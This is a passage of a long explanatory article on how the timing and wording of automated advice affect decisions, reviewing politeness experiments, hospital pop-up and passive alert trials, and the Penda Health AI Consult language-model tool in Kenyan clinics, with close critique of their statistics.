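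Students chose the chatbot's false answer on 25% of questions with neutral wording and 20% with polite wording. These figures are consistent with the overall quiz scores only if they are percentages of all 30 questions, which would mean that students accepted about 7.5 of the nine false answers with neutral wording and 6 with polite wording. Polite wording did not significantly change how often students accepted correct answers or how much they trusted the chatbot. Quiz scores were almost the same, at 69% with polite wording and 68% with neutral wording.

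Students rated the quiz as more mentally demanding with the polite chatbot, and Pak and colleagues think its wording may have made them pay more attention. But the researchers had used AI to add the polite phrases, some of which read strangely. One false answer credits Hearst Castle in California to an invented architect whose forgotten role "warrants polite further inquiry". The odd prose may have made students suspicious, in which case fluent politeness would not protect them from believing false answers.

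Guyton attributes the benefit of rude wording to greater attention, and Pak and colleagues explain the benefit of polite wording the same way. Neither experiment measured attention directly, such as by eye tracking. Reliance explains both results more easily, because people in each experiment relied more on the machine when its messages were less polite. That reliance helped when the list of taxis was good and hurt when the quiz answers were false. The fire-fighting experiment fits this explanation less well, because people there were least aware of their surroundings when a friendly assistant gave them poor advice.

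### Effects on trust

Other follow-ups have examined people's attitudes to machines. *The role of automation etiquette and pedigree in automation trust and dependence* (Spain and Madhavan, 2009) studied etiquette together with pedigree, which is roughly a machine's reputation for expertise. Reputation can matter even when the machine's behaviour does not change. In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, Spain and Bliss gave 41 students an aid for finding targets in radar images, describing it to some as highly advanced and to others as obsolete. When the images were poor and the aid's stated confidence was 75%, students who believed it was advanced reported a target in 20.3 of 24 trials, compared with 17.8 for the others. Both groups received the aid's advice at the same point, after the image had disappeared.

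Flathmann, McNeese and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the impact and design of AI teammate etiquette*, compared AI teammates that followed traditional rules of machine etiquette with teammates that ignored them. People trusted the well-mannered teammates more and thought that both the AI and the whole team performed better, but they differed in which behaviours they liked. Because the researchers varied the rules together, the ratings cannot be used to separate the effect of each rule. Perceived team performance may also differ from actual performance.

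*Polite speech strategies and their impact on drivers' trust in autonomous vehicles* reports two experiments on vehicles that asked for help, gave reasons for their requests or thanked the driver. Drivers found polite vehicles more sociable and trustworthy, and their instructions more acceptable. These results suggest that people will like a courteous machine, but an engine monitor must also help them find the fault.

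### Courteous timing and courteous words

Pak and colleagues present Guyton's result as the opposite of the 2004 finding. They suggest that good manners help with simple automation, which organizes information, and that bad manners help with more advanced automation, which recommends a decision. They put the 2004 engine aid in the simpler class. But Guyton also tested a simple aid, the unsorted list, and students did no better with it when the feedback was polite. So the type of automation alone doesn't explain the difference. A simpler explanation is that the two experiments don't conflict, because the 2004 experiment changed when advice arrived, while Guyton's changed how the system commented on answers people had already given.

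The proposed mechanisms for the 2004 result also depend mostly on timing. A pilot who is reading the pressure ratio can lose their place whether the message is "Would you mind checking the exhaust temperature?" or a direct order to check it. The polite request may even do more harm because it is longer. In the chatbot study, politeness added an average of 8 to 10 words to each answer. At four words a second, reading that many extra words would keep a pilot's eyes off the gauges for at least two more seconds. Conversely, an aid can deliver "Check exhaust temperature", which has no polite phrasing, in a way that satisfies all three of Parasuraman and Miller's rules for patience.

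An experiment could separate the effects of timing and wording by testing four versions of the engine aid, each either patient or interruptive and either polite or blunt. The most useful comparison would be between the blunt, patient aid and the polite, interruptive one. If timing produced the 2004 result, people should diagnose more faults correctly with the blunt, patient aid, even if they say they prefer the polite one. The researchers would also need to score separately the faults on which the advice was wrong, since the chatbot results suggest that wording could matter most there.

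## Hospital trials of pop-up and passive alerts

Hospitals have tested automated advice on far more people than any laboratory has. Their results seem to contradict the flight-simulator experiment, because interruptive alerts often change what clinicians do, while passive alerts are often missed. However, most of these studies vary whether an alert appears or whether it blocks work, and keep its timing fixed. Many also measure whether clinicians followed the advice rather than whether they reached the right diagnosis.

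### How a record system alerts a clinician

A hospital's electronic record system checks a patient's data against rules or a statistical model when triggered by an event, such as the patient checking in or a clinician opening the patient's chart, starting an order or finishing one. If the data meet the criteria, the system displays an alert. The table shows three ways to warn a doctor that a new antibiotic will strengthen the effect of a blood thinner the patient already takes.

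| Form | What the doctor sees | What the doctor has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Passive alert | Coloured text under the order, or an icon in a side panel | Nothing |
| Pop-up | A window over the order | Accept the advice, give a reason for rejecting it, or close the window |
| Hard stop | A window stating that the order cannot go through | Give up the order or get it approved, usually by phoning the pharmacy |

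### Prompting doctors to ask about suicide

The strongest evidence for interrupting comes from three neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Some neurological conditions raise the risk of suicide, but the clinics did not screen every patient for suicide risk. Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, tested two ways of prompting clinicians to screen a patient. When a patient checked in, a statistical model used their diagnoses, medications, past visits and demographic details to estimate the probability that they would attempt suicide within 30 days. If the estimate was at least 2%, the system randomly selected either a pop-up or a passive notice. This happened at 596 of 7,732 visits over six months.

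The passive notice consisted of the words "elevated suicide risk score" in a panel that summarized the patient's record. Clinicians who held the pointer over it saw the same window that opened automatically in the pop-up group. An earlier version of the paper, *Randomized Controlled Comparative Effectiveness Trial of Risk Model-Guided Clinical Decision Support*, explains that the passive design came from clinicians, who wanted to respond when they were ready.

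| | Pop-up | Passive notice |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 289 | 307 |
| Clinician chose to assess suicide risk | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) |
| Clinician documented an assessment | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) |
| Documented assessments as a share of decisions to assess | 52% | 92% |

Clinicians were about 11 times as likely to choose an assessment when they got the pop-up. Chance cannot plausibly explain a difference that large, but part of it may come from the trial counting a decision only when a clinician selected an option in the alert window. Nearly half of the pop-up group's decisions to assess were not reflected in the patient's notes. Some of those clinicians may have asked about suicide without writing it down, and others may have selected the option just to close the window. A clinician who read the passive notice and asked the patient without opening the window was not counted as deciding to assess.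 The notes are better evidence, and they still show a six-to-one difference in favour of the pop-up.

In the same months a year earlier, with neither alert in use, clinicians documented an assessment in 64 of 832 comparable visits, or 8%. The pop-up nearly tripled that rate, but the passive notice, oddly, seems to have halved it. Since the same clinicians could receive either form, some may have taken the absence of a pop-up as a sign that the patient was at low risk.

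The counting method may also be a cause. Walsh and colleagues give the same totals, 63 and 11, for documented assessments after a decision to assess and for documented assessments in all visits. Either nobody documented an assessment without first selecting the option to assess, or the totals leave those assessments out. If clinicians kept documenting assessments at the previous year's rate in the remaining visits, the true documentation rates would be about 26% with pop-ups and 11% with passive notices. Pop-ups would still be clearly better, but only by a factor of 2.4.

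The pop-up also appeared rarely. The trial's 71 clinicians saw it 289 times in six months, or about four times each, so they had little chance to tire of it. Walsh and colleagues acknowledge alert fatigue as a disadvantage of pop-ups, but their trial cannot show how well this one would work if every other specialty added its own.

The trial also cannot show whether the screening prevented any suicides. The researchers found no record of suicidal thoughts or attempts within 30 days in either group. The model's estimates averaged about 3.4%, which would mean roughly 19 attempts among the 561 patients. Vanderbilt's records would miss attempts that other hospitals treated, but the gap suggests that the model overestimated the risk in these clinics. The model did better in an earlier test in which clinicians saw no alerts. Vanderbilt University Medical Center reports that one in 23 of the patients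 the model flagged in that test later reported suicidal thoughts.

Pop-ups can change prescribing as well. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a 2025 review of 69 studies, found that most of the alerts were interruptive and that almost all the studies reported better prescribing. In a 2026 study, *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing*, the share of sinusitis patients who received the best antibiotic treatment rose from 7% to 30% after a clinic system introduced a pop-up. Clinicians typically took seven seconds to respond to it.

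### A near hard stop that delayed treatment

Warfarin, a blood thinner, is much more likely to cause bleeding in patients who also take the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. At two hospitals in Philadelphia, pharmacists already phoned clinicians who ordered both. In *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, Strom and Schinnar (2011) describe a trial published in 2010. Starting in August 2006, their team randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians to either the existing phone calls or a stronger measure, a near-hard-stop alert.

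The near hard stop was a window stating that the combination was prohibited unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. Clinicians could get past it by calling the pharmacist or by indicating that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular type of pneumonia. They used the pneumonia exception only seven times.

The researchers counted an alert as successful if the clinician did not order the drug again within ten minutes. By this measure, 57% of the 194 alerts succeeded. In the comparison group, clinicians did not reorder the drug on 13.5% of the 148 occasions when an alert would have appeared. The alert worked best in the first three months and then became steadily less effective.

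The university's review board had initially questioned whether it was ethical to deny the comparison group an alert that seemed so obviously useful. It later stopped the trial early because four patients got treatment late or not at all. One got the antibiotic three days late, another, who was critically ill, did not get it as a preventive treatment, and the other two got their warfarin one and three days late.

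These four were among only 52 patients involved in the alerts, or about one in 13. The trial shows that a near hard stop can keep patients from getting drugs they need. Strom and Schinnar found no infection or blood clot that the delays could have caused. They could not determine whether the delays did more harm than the bleeding that the alert may have prevented would have done, as doing so would have required a further review of patients' records.

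It also shows a flaw in the ten-minute measure, which would count it as a success if a clinician gave up on a drug that the patient urgently needed. The 2025 review of prescribing alerts reports another possible harm. Surgical infections rose after a hospital introduced an alert meant to shorten antibiotic courses in heart surgery.

### Kidney-injury alerts and deaths at two hospitals

Acute kidney injury is an abrupt drop in the kidneys' ability to filter blood. It causes no symptoms, so clinicians often miss it. In *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021) compared a pop-up alert with usual care in 6,030 patients at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island. They did not test a passive alert.

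The window opened whenever a clinician authorized to write orders opened an affected patient's chart. It had an option to add the diagnosis to the patient's problem list and a link to a menu of tests, but no recommendations tailored to the patient. After a clinician agreed or disagreed with the diagnosis, the window did not reopen for 48 hours for that clinician only. Typically, seven clinicians received the alert for each patient, so many of them may have been reading about a problem that a colleague was already handling.

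The pop-up changed care slightly. Clinicians recorded the diagnosis for 70% of patients in the alert group and 63% in the usual-care group, and ordered intravenous fluids for 38% and 35%. But patients in the alert group did no better. Within 14 days, 21.3% of them and 20.9% of the usual-care group had a worse kidney injury, needed dialysis or died. Wilson and colleagues note that acute kidney injury has many forms and no proven remedy, so a clinician who learns of it may have no useful way to respond.

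The most worrying result came from the two hospitals that did not train doctors. There, 59 of 379 patients in the alert group died (15.6%), compared with 33 of 386 in the usual-care group (8.6%). There are good reasons to take this seriously:

- A difference this large would rarely arise by chance in a single comparison (p = 0.003).
- Adjusting for age, illness and other differences between the groups reduced the relative risk of death from 1.82 to 1.58, but did not eliminate it.
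- Two years before the trial, the death rate among similar patients at these hospitals was also 8.6%, so the usual-care group does not seem to have been unusually lucky.

There is also good reason for doubt, because Wilson and colleagues had planned to compare hospitals but divided them into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the results. There are 15 ways to choose two hospitals out of six, and correcting for that many comparisons would raise the p value to about 0.045, before allowing for the several outcomes they examined. This correction may be too strict, since teaching status is a natural way to divide hospitals.

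The overall death rate was 8.9% in both groups, so the extra deaths at two hospitals were offset by fewer deaths at the other four. This pattern could arise by chance even if the alert had no effect. The researchers could not explain the extra deaths by fluids, drugs, specialist consultations, the type of clinician who saw the alert or the number of other alerts.

Wilson and colleagues say these analyses should only generate hypotheses, which seems right. But their statement that the assumption of minimal risk "proved incorrect" goes further than their evidence. Their hypothesis that alerts may distract clinicians from more important care is the closest to the harm in the flight simulator, but the trial did not record what clinicians were doing when the window opened.

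Later research on kidney alerts has had mixed results. In *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024) combined 13 studies with 41,837 patients. Alerts were associated with less worsening of the injury and more dialysis, but not with fewer deaths. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, a randomized trial from 2024, notes that seven of ten earlier non-randomized studies reported better outcomes for patients, while the three randomized trials had less favourable results. This difference is a reason to be careful with before-and-after results such as the one for sinusitis.

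### Missed notices and ignored warnings

Passive alerts can fail because clinicians overlook them. In a small laboratory study, *Interruptive Versus Noninterruptive Clinical Decision Support*, Blecker, Pandya and colleagues (2019) had 12 hospital clinicians in New York try both forms of an alert that recommended a heart-failure drug. The clinicians were asked to order routine blood tests for an imaginary patient. The pop-up opened when they began the order, and the passive version was a link in a sidebar. Seven of the 12 did not notice the link quickly and needed the researchers to point it out. Four of those seven had just seen the same advice in the pop-up.

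Everyone could see the pop-up, but many found it got in the way, and one doctor said they paid less attention to an alert when it was mandatory. Preferences seemed to depend on the job. A second-year resident who reviewed every patient's checklist at the end of the day preferred the sidebar. A first-year resident who worked from a to-do list thought the pop-up would be useful, because they could write the task down. Some clinicians suggested combining the two, with a passive notice that turns into a pop-up if nobody has dealt with it by the end of the day. A study of twelve people can reveal problems with a design, but it is too small to show which form works better. Blecker and colleagues add that the few earlier studies comparing how often clinicians act on the two forms did not consistently favour pop-ups.

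A passive alert may work well if it is in the right place. *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* (Horng, Joseph and colleagues, 2019) studied a Boston emergency department that put a red highlight around the checkbox for any order already placed during the patient's visit. After adjusting for workload and existing trends, the researchers estimated that accidental duplicates fell by 49% for laboratory tests and 40% for scans and X-rays. The raw yearly totals fell less, by 39% and 18%. Duplicate drug orders, which were already rare, did not change significantly.

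The study had no comparison group, but the result makes sense. Clinicians have to look at a checkbox to tick it, so they are likely to see the highlight before they have made up their minds. Horng and colleagues point out that pop-ups generally appear after the clinician has finished the order. The Vanderbilt notice, unlike the highlight, was in a panel that clinicians had no particular reason to read at that moment.

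Researchers often measure alert fatigue by the override rate, the percentage of alerts that do not change what clinicians do. *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* (Cha, Jung and colleagues, 2020) analysed 2.7 million drug alerts at a hospital in Seoul, where warnings appear as coloured text under the order and never block it. Doctors overrode 61.9% of them, compared with 49% to 94% in earlier reports. The override rate began to climb after about a year, and in the last six months it was about 5 percentage points higher than in the first twelve months. It rose more among doctors who received more alerts. The rise looks like alert fatigue, which suggests that removing pop-ups does not prevent fatigue. But the doctors may also have learned which warnings they could safely ignore.

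The override rate does not show which of these explanations is correct, because it counts sensible and dangerous overrides alike. Suppose two hospitals each show 100 alerts, of which 10 matter. Doctors at the first hospital override the 90 unimportant alerts and follow the 10 that matter. Doctors at the second follow 10 at random, so on average they override 9 of the 10 that matter. Both hospitals have an override rate of 90%, but only the second has a problem with fatigue.

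Khan and Schnipper cite research in which clinicians ignored as many as 96% of alerts. In another study they cite, pop-ups appeared 53,106 times a month on a health system's wards and took about 71 hours of clinicians' time. That is only about five seconds per pop-up, so any serious harm probably comes from disrupting other work or from clinicians getting into the habit of closing pop-ups without reading them.

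Their interviews also help explain why alerts accumulate. Committees worried more about a missing warning than about an unnecessary one, and adding a pop-up was often easier than fixing the process that caused a problem. The information systems team reviewed alerts that clinicians almost never accepted, usually those with acceptance rates of 1% or less, and retired at most two a month out of thousands. A member of the team considered 20% acceptance really good. An alert can seem worth keeping when a committee considers it alone, even though the alerts together wear out the people who receive them.

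### Matching the alert to the danger and the work in hand

The clinicians Khan and Schnipper interviewed thought an alert should take account of what the clinician was doing as well as how serious the danger was. One said they might click through an alert while quickly entering orders for several patients, because they were paying less attention. An alert that blocks work can therefore still go unread when the clinician is busy.

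Several of their suggestions resemble the rules of the patient aid in the flight simulator. One clinician wanted to deal with less urgent alerts in a batch, another to receive them in the afternoon, when doctors write their notes, and a third to minimize an alert and return to it later. Khan and Schnipper propose a "focus mode" that would hold back non-critical alerts until a busy period is over. They also describe a system that would avoid redundant messages by not showing a sepsis warning if the doctor's orders indicated that they already knew about the patient's low blood pressure.

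These proposals come from a small and possibly unusual group. The researchers emailed about 444 clinicians and got four positive replies, then recruited 11 more whom colleagues had suggested. Even for the clinicians interviewed, a good moment for an alert was hard to find. One senior doctor gave the example of an alert at discharge about a critical test result from five days earlier. That is too late, but the doctor thought the better places for it were already noisy. Some hospitals are trying to fix the timing of their alerts. *Right Idea, Wrong Time* (2025) describes how a large health system redesigned three pop-ups to fit better with how its clinicians work.

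*Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges* (Gellad, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial now under way that should provide better evidence on blocking. The researchers randomly assigned primary care practices to usual care, a passive flag for patients at elevated risk of an opioid overdose, or the flag plus pop-ups. The pop-ups open while a doctor is prescribing. For example, a doctor who prescribes an opioid with a benzodiazepine, a type of sedative, is asked for a reason but can dismiss the pop-up or defer it until later in the visit.

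Unlike the Vanderbilt trial, this one has a usual-care group over the same period, so it can show whether a passive flag is better than usual care. The researchers expect results by mid-2027. They will score how safely doctors prescribe, because overdoses are too rare to compare in a trial of this size. Their main comparison is between usual care and the flag plus pop-ups. They expect a smaller difference between the flag alone and the flag plus pop-ups, so the trial may not detect it.

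### Starting a neglected task and interrupting a current one

The Vanderbilt pop-up prompted neurologists to assess a patient's suicide risk at the start of a visit, when they were not already doing so and, judging by the previous year, probably would not have. But the interruptive engine aid gave Parasuraman and Miller's participants advice while they were already working on the diagnosis, telling them to do what they were doing or to move on.

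This difference also explains why patient messages worked in the simulator and failed in the clinic. A patient message is timed to the user's current step in a task, and a neglected task has no current step. A pilot diagnosing an engine fault has a reason to look at the engine display and will probably see a message there, but a neurologist who is not thinking about suicide has no reason to look for a notice about it.

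The pop-up interrupted the neurologist's work with the patient, but Walsh and colleagues did not measure whether clinicians missed a neurological problem or made a worse diagnosis after seeing it. Any harm may have been small, because the alert came at the start of the visit, before most of the reasoning had begun. Alerts about a decision the clinician is already making, such as those from a language-model checker used in Kenya, are more like the engine aid.

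The studies also measured different things. The 42% in the Vanderbilt trial is the compliance rate, or how often people did what the alert recommended, while Parasuraman and Miller measured how often people found the right fault. Higher compliance can make decisions better or worse, depending on the advice. Suppose an alert recommends stopping a drug for 100 patients, and a pop-up raises compliance from 20% to 90%, with clinicians following good and bad advice equally often. If stopping is right for 70 of the patients, the number of correct decisions rises from 38 to 66. If it is right for only 30, the number falls from 62 to 34. A researcher who measured only compliance would judge the pop-up equally successful in both cases.

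Compliance is a reasonable goal for suicide screening, because a needless conversation usually does little harm and a missed risk can be fatal. It is a much worse goal for drug orders, as shown by the four patients in Philadelphia who missed treatment or had to wait for it.

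## The AI Consult studies in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a company that runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, spent more than a year working out when an AI should give advice during a diagnosis. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a supervised internship but is not a doctor. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the clinician's notes to a large language model and displays the model's comments. It comments on a case the clinician is already working on, unlike the Vanderbilt pop-up.

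Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe the design in unusual detail, including the versions that failed. Penda started in 2019 with fixed rules for some common conditions. Within a year, adherence to national guidelines rose from 40% to over 90%, but the rules could not cover the variety of problems patients brought in.

### A version that waited for a request

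In version 1, which Penda introduced in February 2024, clinicians clicked a button and chose the kind of feedback they wanted. Because the advice appeared only on request, it could hardly interrupt them, but Korom and colleagues report that clinicians used version 1 in only about 60% of visits.

Even that figure may be too high. In *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) found that clinicians used the tool in 21.7% of 258,106 visits between February and the start of October 2024. Use rose from 4% to 47% over those months, so it may have reached 60% later in the year.

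Interviews suggested that clinicians who recognized a familiar problem often saw no need to ask for a second opinion, and that some saved the tool for complex cases. This is a weakness of any tool that gives advice only on request, because a clinician who is confident in a wrong diagnosis has no reason to ask about it.

Clinicians who did ask for feedback often left their notes unchanged. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits in which clinicians had requested the longest form of feedback. In 62% of these visits, the clinician made no change in response. In 362 visits, the clinician kept to a potentially harmful plan although the tool had given helpful advice.

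The reviewers also judged that 115 responses (7.8%) contained harmful recommendations, whereas Penda's staff had found none in an earlier audit of 100 cases. If the true rate were 7.8%, an audit of that size would find none only about three times in 10,000, so the two groups probably applied different standards.

Clinicians wholly or partly followed 58% of the harmful recommendations, while the tool reduced the risk in only 22% of the records that initially had a safety problem. In many of the most serious cases, however, the model endorsed a mistake that was already in the notes. A clinician can follow such advice by doing nothing, whereas helpful advice requires a correction. The difference may therefore partly reflect the same reluctance to revise a judgement that Fogliato's radiologists showed.

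### Finding the right trigger

Version 2, introduced in January 2025, reviews every visit in the background. It checks the patient's complaint and vital signs, the history and examination, the tests, the diagnosis and the treatment, and gives each a colour. Green means no concerns and appears as a tick. Yellow is a passive alert, shown as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, though they do not have to follow the advice.

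An early design had only the red pop-ups. When nothing appeared, clinicians could not tell whether the model had found no problem or was still working, so they waited for a possible alert. With the green tick, they knew they could carry on. Silence delays people who are expecting a result, although the patient aid in the 2004 flight simulator could stay silent when it had nothing to add.

The hardest choice was when to trigger the review. The designers first tried running it at what seemed a natural break, when the clinician sent the patient to another room, such as the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient, and it was awkward to take it back. Running the review too early was no better, because its comments came before the clinician could use them.

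After several attempts, the designers settled on running AI Consult when the clinician leaves an important field after typing in it. In one case, a clinician diagnosed only bacterial tonsillitis in a two-year-old whose blood test also showed anaemia. A red alert about the anaemia appeared, and the clinician added iron deficiency to the diagnosis. If the alert had appeared at the handover to the pharmacy, the mother might already have heard that her child had only tonsillitis.

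The trigger resembles the patient aid's rule of waiting until the current query is finished. However, it depends on when the clinician types, which may not be when they decide. Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicine, so the advice came too late. To get the advice in time, clinicians had to type during the visit. Penda coached them to do this, which was a major change for some.

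### The repeated pop-ups

Testing revealed a bug that made AI Consult behave much like the interruptive aid in the simulator. It could work like this:

1. A clinician enters the patient's complaint, forgets the vital signs and begins typing the clinical notes.
2. A red pop-up about the missing vital signs appears while the notes are half written.
3. The clinician acknowledges the pop-up. The software treats this as a signal to review the notes.
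4. The model finds that the notes are incomplete and returns another red result, which opens a second pop-up.
5. The clinician acknowledges that one too, and the software reviews the unfinished notes again.

The engineers fixed the bug by changing the trigger so that acknowledging an earlier alert no longer started a review. Until then, the software had prompted clinicians to complete notes they were still writing. Korom and colleagues describe the cycle as painful and say it led to alert fatigue, but they did not measure its effect on diagnosis.

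### Thresholds and speed

A well-timed alert can be unwelcome if it concerns something trivial. Penda set the thresholds mainly by rewriting the model's instructions and giving it examples of red, yellow and green cases. Missing vital signs remained a red alert, because clinicians need them to choose tests and make a diagnosis. Gaps in the patient's history had produced too many red alerts, so the designers made that threshold more lenient. According to OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), the designers also had to stop alerts about missing blood pressure readings for children, which Penda does not routinely take.

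Korom and colleagues checked the colours against physicians' ratings of the final notes. The table shows how often the physicians found an error when the last result in that category was red, yellow or green.

| Final result | Errors in diagnosis | Errors in treatment | Errors in choice of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% | 29% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% | 33% |
| Green | 21% | 34% | 31% |

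Red results indicated a higher risk for diagnosis and treatment, but the colour made no clear difference for tests. Making clinicians stop for a red alert about tests is therefore hard to justify. The figure for tests is uncertain because relatively few visits ended with a red result for them. All these figures also cover only the results that remained at the end of the visit, so they leave out red alerts that clinicians had already dealt with.

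Slow responses were also part of the timing problem. The model takes a few seconds, and by then the clinician may be typing in the next field. A red pop-up can therefore interrupt one step with advice about the previous one, even when the trigger works as intended. In the first weeks of use, responses slowed sharply as more clinicians used the tool at once. Penda rewrote the code and brought the average response time below three seconds.

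For the same reason, Penda preferred a fast model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, to reasoning models, which take longer to respond but do better on difficult medical questions. An invented example shows why this could be sensible. If a slow model is right 95% of the time but responds before the clinician has settled on a plan in only 60% of visits, it gives correct advice in time in 57% of visits. A fast model that is right 85% of the time and responds in time in 95% of visits does so in 81%. Korom and colleagues do not report a comparison between models. Models have improved a great deal since GPT-4o, so choosing a fast one now might not sacrifice as much accuracy.

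### The first study

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the software ran in "shadow mode", which logged the model's results without displaying them. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits in total, but their two groups add up to 39,579. Someone probably swapped two digits, because OpenAI, which funded the study and employs several of its authors, gives the size of one group as 20,859 instead of 20,589.

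A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 of these visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool. In the main period, from March, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. They also made 32% fewer errors in taking the patient's history and 10% fewer in choosing tests. The reduction in diagnostic errors amounts to one fewer in every 18 visits, which implies errors in about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it. Two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error, so the absolute rates are uncertain.

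The benefits seemed smaller in the first month, which Penda treated as an induction period:

| Reduction in errors (95% interval) | Induction period | Main period |
|---|---|---|
| History | 17% (5 to 27) | 32% (22 to 41) |
| Choice of tests | 14% (3 to 24) | 10% (1 to 19) |
| Diagnosis | 6% (−6 to 17) | 16% (7 to 24) |
| Treatment | 4% (−3 to 11) | 13% (7 to 18) |

At the start, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with at least one red result unresolved, so displaying the alerts made little difference. By the end, the figure had fallen to 20% for clinicians with AI Consult and stayed at 40% for the others. In between, Penda improved the software's speed and reliability, sent colleagues to coach clinicians, and began telling each clinician how often they left red alerts unresolved and how they ranked against their peers.

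Korom and colleagues credit much of the larger effect to this campaign. But the evidence that errors fell further in the main period is weaker than it looks in the table. A direct comparison of the two periods, calculated from the published intervals, gives p values of about 0.18 for diagnosis, 0.07 for treatment and 0.04 for history, and only the difference for history is significant. Even if all the differences are real, the study cannot separate the effect of faster, more reliable alerts from that of pressure to act on them.

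Clinicians also seemed to learn from the alerts. The share of visits in which the model's first result in any category was red fell from 45% to 35% in the group with AI Consult, while it stayed between 45% and 50% in the other group. This is encouraging because a clinician who avoids a mistake needs no interruption. But they may partly have learned to write notes that produced fewer red results. Their notes grew from about 500 to 600 characters, and the physicians who rated the visits saw only the notes. Some of the apparent improvement in care may therefore reflect better record-keeping, especially for history.

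Visits were longer with AI Consult, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. Over 20 patients, a difference of that size adds more than an hour to a clinician's day. Patients did not report a clear benefit. When Penda phoned them about a week later, 3.8% of the AI group and 4.3% of the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that was not statistically significant.

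Two patients died in cases where the clinician did not see, or may not have seen, AI Consult's warnings. The first, a young adult with chest pain, saw a clinician in the group without AI Consult. The software had logged several red results calling for closer examination of the heart and lungs, but shadow mode hid them from the clinician. The second, an infant with low oxygen levels, was in the AI Consult group and died during the induction period, when red alerts did not always appear. The model had recommended oxygen, but Penda could not establish whether the clinician saw the advice. Korom and colleagues consider both deaths potentially preventable. Nobody can know whether the advice would have saved either patient, but withholding an alert also carries risks.

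### The randomized trial

The first study relied mainly on written notes. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) tested whether AI Consult improved patients' health. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The trial was cluster-randomized, meaning that each clinician's patients were assigned as a group.

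The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. It included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. Physicians who did not know a patient's group decided which cases counted as failures. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%).

After statistical adjustment, however, the odds ratio was 0.77, with a 95% interval from 0.55 to 1.08. The odds of an event are the number of people who have it divided by the number who do not. A ratio of 0.77 therefore means that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. In the raw figures the ratio was 1.08, meaning the odds were 8% higher with AI. Accounts of the trial differ as a result. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary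 care trial* gives the raw rates, while Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), a republished report by the US broadcaster NPR, describes a 23% decrease in treatment failures.

Both can be right, because the two groups did not have the same mix of clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients were in the AI group and 401 in the control group. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at the clinics that supplied most of the AI patients, the AI group will look worse overall even if the tool helps at every clinic. An invented example with two clinics shows how:

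| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with a high failure rate | 30 of 1,000 (3%) | 16 of 400 (4%) |
| Clinic with a low failure rate | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 (1%) |
| Both clinics | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

AI reduces failures by a quarter at each clinic, but the combined failure rate is higher with AI because most patients in the AI group attended the clinic where failures are common. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. The trial's model corrects for it by allowing each clinic to have its own underlying failure rate. The model also allows each clinician a separate rate, so that one with many patients and many failures does not dominate the result.

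This is the likely explanation, but Agweyu and colleagues do not publish the failure rates at each clinic, which are needed to confirm it. They report that the estimates favoured AI at 14 of the 16 clinics. This is weaker support than 14 independent results would be, because their model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

Even the adjusted result does not show that AI Consult prevented treatment failures. The interval corresponds to anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, which includes no effect. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a drop in failures from 2% to 1%, which was optimistic for a tool that only gives advice. One of them, Bilal Mateen, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 patients.

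### Better ratings and partly followed advice

The trial found clearer effects on the notes. An expert panel reviewed 2,000 visits and rated the diagnoses more highly in the AI group, with an odds ratio of 1.74 (95% interval 1.28 to 2.36). The treatment plans and the completeness of the notes improved by similar amounts. If 70% of the control group's diagnoses had been rated good, for example, an odds ratio of 1.74 would imply about 80% in the AI group, rather than a 74% increase.

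These ratings have the same weakness as those in the first study, since a clinician can write a better note without giving better care. In the trial, clinicians could copy parts of the model's suggestions into the record. The researchers also examined particular decisions and found no significant improvement in the choice of antibiotics, the use of malaria drugs, or the diagnosis of high blood pressure and child malnutrition. Some of these comparisons involved few patients, so they could have missed a moderate benefit.

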